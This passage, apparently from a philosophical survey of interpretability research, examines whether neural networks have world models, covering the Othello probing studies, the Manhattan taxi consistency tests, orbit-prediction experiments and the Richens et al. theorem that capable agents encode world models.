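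Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the success argument for scientific realism to neural networks, which, like scientific theories, make accurate predictions about new cases. They argue that a network's success would be miraculous too if its representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the world.

Training keeps whatever predicts well. This explains how a network became successful, but not what now enables it to predict cases it has never encountered, so it is not an objection to the argument. Devitt made the same point about the selection of theories in his reply to van Fraassen.

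The base-rate criticism of the success argument also applies here, because success is weak evidence for accurate representations if few networks have them. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to, uses the overall frequency of success to estimate this base rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of networks with accurate representations predict well, and 10% of networks without them do. If 31% of all networks predict well, then 30% of all networks have accurate representations, as do about 77% of those that predict well.

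However, the result depends heavily on how often networks succeed without accurate representations. If that figure is 25% instead of 10%, only about 11% of all networks and 28% of the successful ones have accurate representations. Someone who suspects that networks often succeed through memorisation or shallow rules will choose the higher figure. The argument is therefore strongest for successes that memorisation and shallow rules would rarely produce.

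It is also unclear what a language model's representations would have to be accurate about. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, holds that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic output, which their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. A model might answer questions about Paris well because it accurately represents what people write about Paris. Freeborn says that whether a model understands language and whether this gives it a wider understanding of the world are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence.

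*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues that successful prediction supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather. This conclusion is weaker than the one its authors had previously defended. It avoids disputes over what makes an inner state about the weather, but it does not establish representation in Harding's sense, since a state can misrepresent only what it is about. The argument is also only as strong as the success argument in science, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that argument for atoms.

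Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the success argument to researchers' explanations of networks. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations are representations. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were not roughly right about how the network works. This argument is stronger than the one from a network's success. Anderson's mimics produce the same responses by different inner steps, so an explanation that described a mimic's steps could match every output of the network and still get its activations wrong.

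### Explaining the behaviour away

Many sceptics think they can explain everything a language model does without mentioning representations or beliefs, because the model only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation makes beliefs superfluous only if it competes with the explanation that mentions beliefs and is better than it.

Describing a language model as predicting the next token is often compatible with describing it as reasoning. A neuroscientist can describe what happens in someone's brain as they reach for a glass without denying that they want a drink. Similarly, a model that continues "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" predicts the next token, but it may do so by reasoning. "Next-token prediction" describes the model's task but not how the model performs it. Treating such a description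 as an account of the mechanism is a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the "Re-description Fallacy".

The sceptic's explanation, that the model is predicting the next token, is simpler but not always better, because it would fit any output equally well. If a model can track beliefs, it should also do well on other tests of that ability, whereas if it matches superficial patterns, small changes to the stories should confuse it. Both hypotheses are consistent with next-token prediction, so the sceptic's explanation does not help to choose between them.

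Other sceptics object to how models are trained. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might still learn to represent readers' mental states, especially when developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. They add that cognitive scientists can rarely say what history a system needs in order to have a particular mental ability.

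They do accept the sceptic's explanation in one important case. Models learn from many descriptions of conscious experience, and this plausibly explains in full why they can write such descriptions. A model would be about as likely to write that it feels sad whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence is hardly evidence of sadness.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism". On this view, people may attribute beliefs and desires to a language model if it meets the conditions of some plausible and undemanding account of these states, but they should be more cautious about attributing consciousness. One such account is Fodor's representational account of belief.

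They also treat people's widespread tendency to attribute mental states to language models as evidence, though other findings can outweigh it. This is the weakest part of their case, because text that resembles human writing would prompt people to attribute beliefs whether or not the model had states that met Fodor's conditions. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, fooled people even though it followed simple rules and often just turned a user's statement into a question.

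## Othello boards and street maps

To avoid the complications of human text, some researchers train small networks only on sequences of moves. They know exactly which world the moves come from, so they can check whether a network has acquired a world model, meaning information about the states of that world or how they change. In the Othello experiments, this is information about the current board. In the taxi experiments, it covers the taxi's position and how each turn changes it, which depends on the street layout.

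### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who has only the list of moves must therefore work out the current colour of each disc to be sure which moves are legal.

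In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in its training described a board, colours or rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. In games it had not seen, the first version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

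To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new copy on the rest. The copy still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data. This rules out memorisation of whole games, but the network might still have relied on shallow rules about which moves tend to follow which.

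Li and colleagues then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Slightly more flexible probes, which were small two-layer networks, got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of flexible probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so training had evidently added information about the board that the probe could not work out for itself from traces of the moves.

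To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the network did use the information, its predicted moves should now fit the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board.

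The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for such boards, so the result is strong evidence that it meets Harding's Use condition. The result also supports Misrepresentation, because the edited activations represented the actual game incorrectly and the network made correspondingly incorrect predictions.

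### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a complicated, nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler encoding in the same network by labelling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of black or white. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white.

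A black disc on C4 is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is, so a network that encodes ownership changes its encoding of the disc at every turn, even if the disc stays black. A linear probe applies the same weights at every turn, so it cannot recover the disc's colour from this encoding, but a more flexible probe can do so by combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is. Ownership is also more useful than colour for predicting moves, because the rules are the same for both players when discs are described as "mine" and "yours".

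With these labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board just by adding a fixed pattern to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors per position, about as few as with the earlier, more elaborate method. Erasing a disc led to 0.02 errors instead of 2.73. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a single-layer Othello network.

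A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board, when the probes had failed because of the researcher's choice of concepts. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since it may not organise its information in the way that seems sensible to people.

The labels matter less to the claim that the network represents the board. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white and back. Networks using either code could therefore predict the same moves, as Anderson's argument implies. The activations provided evidence about which code the network used that its moves could not.

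### Boards and local rules

This network seems to combine a method that uses its internal board with one that needs less of it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes first got every square right with the layer at which the predicted moves became correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. By then, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler method could be enough. But editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.112 errors per position instead of 1.988.

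Later work found that much of the computation consists of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that many of the network's neurons follow compact logical rules, and that changing those neurons alters its predictions in the expected way. A neuron of this kind might, for example, respond only when one particular square is empty and the next square along a diagonal is "yours". The same study also found computation spread across many neurons that no short rule describes. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong had already described the Othello network as a "bag of heuristics" and not a coherent world model, a finding that Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

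These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if "world model" means information about the current board. A network can use hundreds of local rules to work out the state of each square and the moves that follow from it. But the local rules make it doubtful that the network has one general procedure that works in every position. Its representation of the board could be wrong wherever the rules give the wrong answer.

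*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, and it was over 20% for models trained on championship games.

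They also checked whether the models had learned similar representations. For several pairs of models, they learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to the other's. After mapping, the similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. This seems weaker evidence of a world model than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it more direct. It compares the models with each other and not with the true board, and they could resemble each other simply because they all keep track of the same list of moves. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games, and their most probable move was illegal between 15% and 38% of the time, so a close resemblance between them can hardly show that they all have an accurate board.

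### Histories and continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a high rate of legal moves is poor evidence for a world model, because a network can make nearly perfect predictions without having a nearly perfect world model. If its predictions were perfect after every possible history, the network would follow the rules completely, since any illegal sequence has a first illegal move, which the network would reject.

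In one example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A better test looks further ahead. Consider a town with eight intersections, in which two-way streets join each intersection to its neighbours:

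| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A taxi that starts at 1 can reach 6 by driving east and then south, or south and then east. Both routes end in the same place, so any continuation that is legal after one, such as "east, east, north", is also legal after the other.

A taxi can leave either intersection 2 or intersection 3 to the west, east or south, so a test of the next turn cannot distinguish them. Testing the next two turns reveals the difference, because a taxi can drive west twice from 3 but only once from 2.

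The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this idea to any world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Once we merge states that allow exactly the same continuations, two histories lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are legal after both. If two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other.

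Vafa and colleagues turned each half of the theorem into a test. They counted a continuation as acceptable to a model if the model gave every token in it a probability above 1%.

- **Compression:** The tester picks two histories that lead to the same state and draws 30 continuations that the model accepts after one of them. The model passes if it also accepts all 30 after the other.
- **Distinction:** The tester picks histories that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that separate them, such as "west, west" for intersections 3 and 2. Recall is the share of these that the model also treats as legal after only one of the histories. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the states.

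Both tests are purely behavioural, though the tester needs a correct map to run them.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination, and then directions such as "N" and "SW". They based the trips on real taxi rides but generated the routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths with randomly varied street lengths, and as random walks.

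All three models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. A linear probe could usually tell which intersection the taxi had reached. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
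|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with variation | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model almost always distinguished between different states, but it did worse on the compression test, which compares continuations after two histories that led to the same state. It scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared complete continuations.

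The compression test is strict, because a single unacceptable turn in any of the 30 continuations counts as failure. If a model's responses to the two histories differed at only one turn in a hundred, they would agree throughout a 60-turn continuation only about 55% of the time. A low score therefore shows that the model is inconsistent somewhere in the continuations, but not that it misrepresented the taxi's position at the start.

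Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route contained an illegal turn. The resulting map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan's, so the model's errors were not random mistakes in writing down directions.

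### Detours and expert games

To test whether the inconsistency mattered in practice, the researchers forced the taxis to make detours. With some probability at each step, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The shortest-path model completed 99% of trips without detours, but only 69% when the detour probability was 1%, and 8% when it was 10%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of trips when the probability was 50%. At 75% it completed 74%, or 51% if the researchers substituted the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability instead of a random one.

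The random-walk model was probably more robust because its training routes wandered all over the city. Efficient routes rarely put a taxi in an inefficient place, so a model trained only on them gets little training in which moves are possible there.

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues and found a similar contrast. The network trained on random games scored 98% for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first network still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with only 5% for the second.

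The championship network had a partly accurate representation of the board. Li and colleagues' flexible probes got 9.4% of its squares wrong, or about six out of 64, against about 25% for an untrained network. Because the championship network had learned to predict what experts play, it might give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%, and the test would count that move as rejected. It had also learned from far fewer games than the network it was compared with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expert play.

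Vafa and colleagues found inconsistencies in general-purpose language models too. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 21% for compression, and the highest score among the eight models was 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would perform.

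### What the failures refute

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the random-walk model was very far from having recovered the street map. Their tests refute a more specific claim, that the model has an accurate map, always correctly represents the taxi's position on it, and consistently uses both to choose its turns. A model that did all this would pass every test, so a failure shows that at least one part of the claim is false, but not which part.

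The model might have a partial map, with some streets right and others missing or wrong. It might have an accurate map but lose track of the taxi, or it might have the right information and sometimes fail to use it. The reconstructed map could not distinguish these possibilities, because the algorithm had to explain every illegal turn by adding a street that does not exist. It would add a false street even if the model had a perfect map and made the turn because it misjudged the taxi's position. Anderson pointed out the same problem with experiments on mental images, which always test a representation together with the processes that use it.

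### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern characteristic of that intersection. By checking which pattern was closest, they identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

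They then tested whether the model used these patterns. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its position with the pattern for another intersection, which was also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been correct from the new position. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never when they left the pattern unchanged.

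It was harder to establish that the model represents the streets. The researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a legal turn, and looked at which other intersection's pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes that predicted the next intersection were right 89.2% of the time at intersections outside their training data. These results are good evidence that the model encodes most of the street map, though they do not show that it encodes every street correctly.

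A map and a position are enough to avoid illegal turns but not to reach a destination. The model also had a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set the compass to north or south, the taxi went that way. The taxi's turns stayed legal after they removed the compass, but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

The model failed Vafa and colleagues' tests largely because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. The pattern for the taxi's true position is usually the strongest. If it weakens, another intersection's pattern can exceed it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's.

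The pattern was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in the model's training data, but 5.4% of those in the test used to reconstruct the map. In rides where a wrong intersection had displaced the correct one enough to cause an illegal turn, removing the interfering activity cut the probability of such turns by 80%.

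The same cause explains much of the compression result. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same state, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both histories identified the correct intersection. The errors came later, during long and unusual continuations. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98% to 17%, although the activations still identified the correct starting intersection nearly every time.

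In Chomsky's terms, the model had more competence than its performance suggested, and a further intervention supports this. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every turn, the compression score rose from 52% to 69%, and the share of trips completed despite frequent adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. The model still failed many tests, so either the intervention was imperfect or the model had other problems besides losing track of its position.

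When the taxi model confused two intersections, it often did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar patterns. Vafa and colleagues had found something similar in Othello in 2025. They trained a network further to output the whole board, and even when it got squares wrong, the legal moves on its board were often the same as on the true one. They took this as a sign that the network had recovered only enough of the board to find legal moves. In the taxi model, the similar patterns coexist with an accurate map.

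The evidence for an accurate map is much weaker in the two models trained on shortest paths. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, and their probes for streets were right less than a quarter of the time. Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion may well be right for these two models. Both still had a working goal compass, and they do carry some information about position, since the earlier linear probes had found the current intersection more than 90% of the time. All three models predicted legal next turns almost perfectly, so that measure did not reveal the difference.

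Other researchers have tried to train better models on the same task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports that adding layers improved performance substantially. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network trained this way completed 78.5% of trips with adversarial detours, compared with 63.1% for the original random-walk model, and lost its place about a sixth as often. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores for models trained on shortest paths to predict several tokens ahead.

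### A model that predicts orbits

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. Here the world model is information about the masses, positions and velocities that determine how planets move in Newton's theory. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

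Predicting orbits accurately does not require Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. The researchers therefore tested the network on a new task. They reasoned that the way a learner generalises from a few examples reveals its assumptions, and that a network with a Newtonian world model should generalise according to masses, positions and velocities.

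They first trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, in each of which the answer was a simple function of these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The correct formula is

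F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have inferred that mass from positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the additional training. They also gave a simple comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities. The same procedure then recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the task was possible for a model with the right information.

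In a smaller experiment, three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to supply the remaining values. Most of their answers were poor. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, and the experiment covered only five solar systems.

These results are good evidence against the claim that the orbit network uses Newton's mechanics whenever it would help. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that it constructs a different law of gravity for each sample, because a program that searches for formulas will find some strange formula for almost any set of inaccurate predictions. The network may also have had a different world model, or information about forces that the additional training did not use.

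In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside the released network. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and a network cannot compute the force without an accurate distance. A linear probe on its token encodings explained about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

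Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on simpler data, entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise during training. The information these networks encoded depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 earlier positions, probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's shape and orientation, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With just two positions, probes explained 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

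The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, even though they resembled Kepler more than Newton. Their accuracy alone would have been some evidence of a world model, but weak evidence that the model was Newton's. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the networks may encode these quantities without using them to predict.

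## Computing a model of the world from an agent's choices

The experiments on taxi rides and orbits tested whether particular networks had a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that every system with certain abilities has one. Their theorem is the strongest formal argument for inferring a world model from behaviour. The proof includes an algorithm that computes the model from an agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

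In this theorem, a world model estimates the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Information about the current state alone, such as the Othello network's representation of the board, is not enough.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about an agent in an environment with finitely many states. Suppose that in one state the agent is in a hall, where it can push a sticky door. The door opens with probability P and the agent enters the kitchen; otherwise it stays in the hall. The probabilities never change, the agent always observes which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

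A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as entering the kitchen and then returning to the hall. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of a perfect agent, which has the best possible chance of achieving each goal. If a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n.

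An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its goal and everything that has happened so far. The theorem requires that the agent never choose at random, but it assumes nothing about the mechanism behind the policy or how the agent learned it.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

To estimate P, the algorithm gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Step left, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times.
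- Step right, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

The first step commits the agent to one alternative, and after that only chance determines how often the door opens. A perfect agent therefore takes the first step that is more likely to lead to success. If P is 0.7, the probabilities are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
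| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

Someone who does not know P can estimate it from these choices. A perfect agent starts to step left at k = 7 only if P is between about 0.64 and 0.74. Each choice shows only which alternative is more likely, but the choices for different values of k together show roughly how likely the door is to open. The algorithm uses only the agent's first step, so nobody has to observe the agent pushing the door.

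An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. With a failure rate of 0.5, it must do at least half as well as a perfect agent, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It could not step left at k = 5, because it would then have a 15% chance of success instead of 85%.

More attempts give a more precise estimate. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result, and the first step adds one more, so a goal with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

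|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 with 25 attempts (n = 51) and at most 0.01 with 2,500 attempts (n = 5,001). Cutting this limit to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts. A failure rate of 0.75 only doubles the limits, so an agent that does much worse than a perfect one can still reveal a lot if it meets this standard on deep goals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the limit at n = 51 is about 0.02, which is larger than P itself, so the agent could act as though the door never opened.

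Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

A second theorem shows why the goals need several steps. Suppose an agent pursues only immediate outcomes and must use its next action to get into the kitchen through one of two doors. A perfect agent picks the door more likely to open, but it would make the same choice whether the doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices for all goals of this kind place no limits on any single probability. For example, in an environment where every action has the same effects, every choice is perfect, whatever the probabilities.

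An agent's choices under a single long-term objective also reveal too little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one fixed reward carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to determine 2,000 transition probabilities. The algorithm succeeds because it compares the agent's choices across different goals.

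### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. In this version, the agent chooses between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. For example, if a perfect agent bets that the door will open twice in a row rather than that it will fail to open once, P² must be at least 1 − P, so P is at least about 0.62.

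The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still worked fairly well. At a goal depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031.

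These agents already had explicit world models and used them to plan. The algorithm had no access to those models, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the algorithm can recover a world model from an agent's choices. But the experiment provides no evidence that an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The proof requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives does at least half as well as a perfect one, and its choices provide no information. The paper also shows that it is enough to use goals with only two possible sequences of sub-goals, such as the runs of successes and failures in the experiment.

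The theorem also holds for agents that cannot fully observe their environment. Surprisingly, this includes environments in which all states look the same and the agent never finds out where it is. Cifuentes explains that after the first step, a perfect agent can achieve these goals just by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually push the door often enough. Only its first step has to reflect the probability. The agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, since the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looked the same could be perfect without any information about the environment, and the theorem would not hold.

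The assumption that the agent does fairly well on every goal is also demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, its failure rate will eventually exceed any fixed limit below 1 as goals get deeper. Small shortcomings can add up. An agent that completes one step 99% as often as a perfect agent would complete 500 such steps in a row less than 1% as often. This result does not refute Richens and colleagues' theorem, because their proof needs only a small set of goals, but it suggests looking for world models that are accurate only in places.

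Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's choices about one transition at a time. In a 625-cell maze, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed their test, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The tester must already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it. They also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, its behaviour may fit an incorrect model of the environment, under which it would be doing well.

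### Savage's theorem and the good regulator

Theorems that derive beliefs from choices are much older. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem, which states that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality choose as if they were maximising expected utility according to a definite set of probabilities. One of these axioms is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

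These probabilities may be badly wrong. Someone who believes that the door opens 10% of the time can satisfy Savage's axioms even if it opens 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues add that it may be possible to assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts purely at random. Their theorem recovers the actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the actual environment. It also requires the agent's goals to be known, whereas Savage's theorem derives both desires and beliefs from preferences.

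The algorithm can also recover mistaken beliefs if the agent chooses well according to its own model of the environment. But this version assumes that the agent has such a model, so it cannot be used to argue that the agent has one.

The good regulator theorem seems closer to what Richens and colleagues prove, but it allows trivial cases. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Its advocates interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state, but it may assign the same action to every state. If a lamp stays off as long as nobody touches the switch, a device that never touches it is a perfect regulator, and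 its policy contains no information about the lamp. Richens and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases because a policy that ignores k cannot do well on all the either-or goals.

### A lookup table that makes the same choices

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to be general must learn a world model. They note that they have proved that the policy encodes the model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

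In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a thought experiment that shows why this matters. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up replies.

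A similar machine could have a table that lists the right action for every goal and history. For the door, one row would list "step right" for k = 6 and another would list "step left" for k = 7. This machine satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, and the algorithm would recover a value of P near 0.7 from its choices. Yet no row contains the number 0.7, and the machine reads only one row at a time. The rows together contain the information about P, but the machine has no separate internal state that represents how often the door opens and guides all the choices that depend on it.

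If the whole table counts as a representation of the environment, then so does any policy that fits the environment, and saying that the agent has an internal model adds nothing to a description of what it does. The theorem still implies that whoever or whatever filled in the table needed information about the environment, and that no agent can become this capable in an environment that is too complicated to learn about.

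An agent could learn and store such a table for the goals that the proof uses. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and 25 attempts allow 26 values of k, so the table needs 52,000 rows for the first steps. Another 400 rows can list which action to take in each state to reach each destination. A phone could easily store this table, and an agent could fill it in by trying each first step many times and recording which succeeded more often.

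The reply is much stronger if the agent must handle every goal. This environment has 100 combinations of state and action, and any set of them can be a goal, so there are about 10³⁰ goals of depth one alone. An agent that does well on so many must work out its choices from something more compact. Storing the 2,000 probabilities would be enough, so an inner model is a good explanation of its success. But this step is abduction, not part of the proof. A large collection of local rules, like those in the Othello network, might also be compact enough.

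Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to proving something about inner states. Suppose an agent has seen someone either lock or unlock a door, and now faces the closed door, which looks the same in both cases. It has to bet on whether the door will open. If its memory is in the same state in both cases, it will choose each bet with the same probability in both, and will often lose in at least one. An agent that rarely bets badly must therefore have different memory states in the two cases. Nayebi's proof allows random choices and requires only that the agent bet well on average.

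This result shows that the memory carries information about the door and that the bet depends on that information, which comes close to meeting Harding's conditions of Information and Use. It does not show that the agent has a general model of doors. A table of complete histories would also distinguish the two cases, since one history includes the locking and the other the unlocking.

### Whether arguments from interventions are circular

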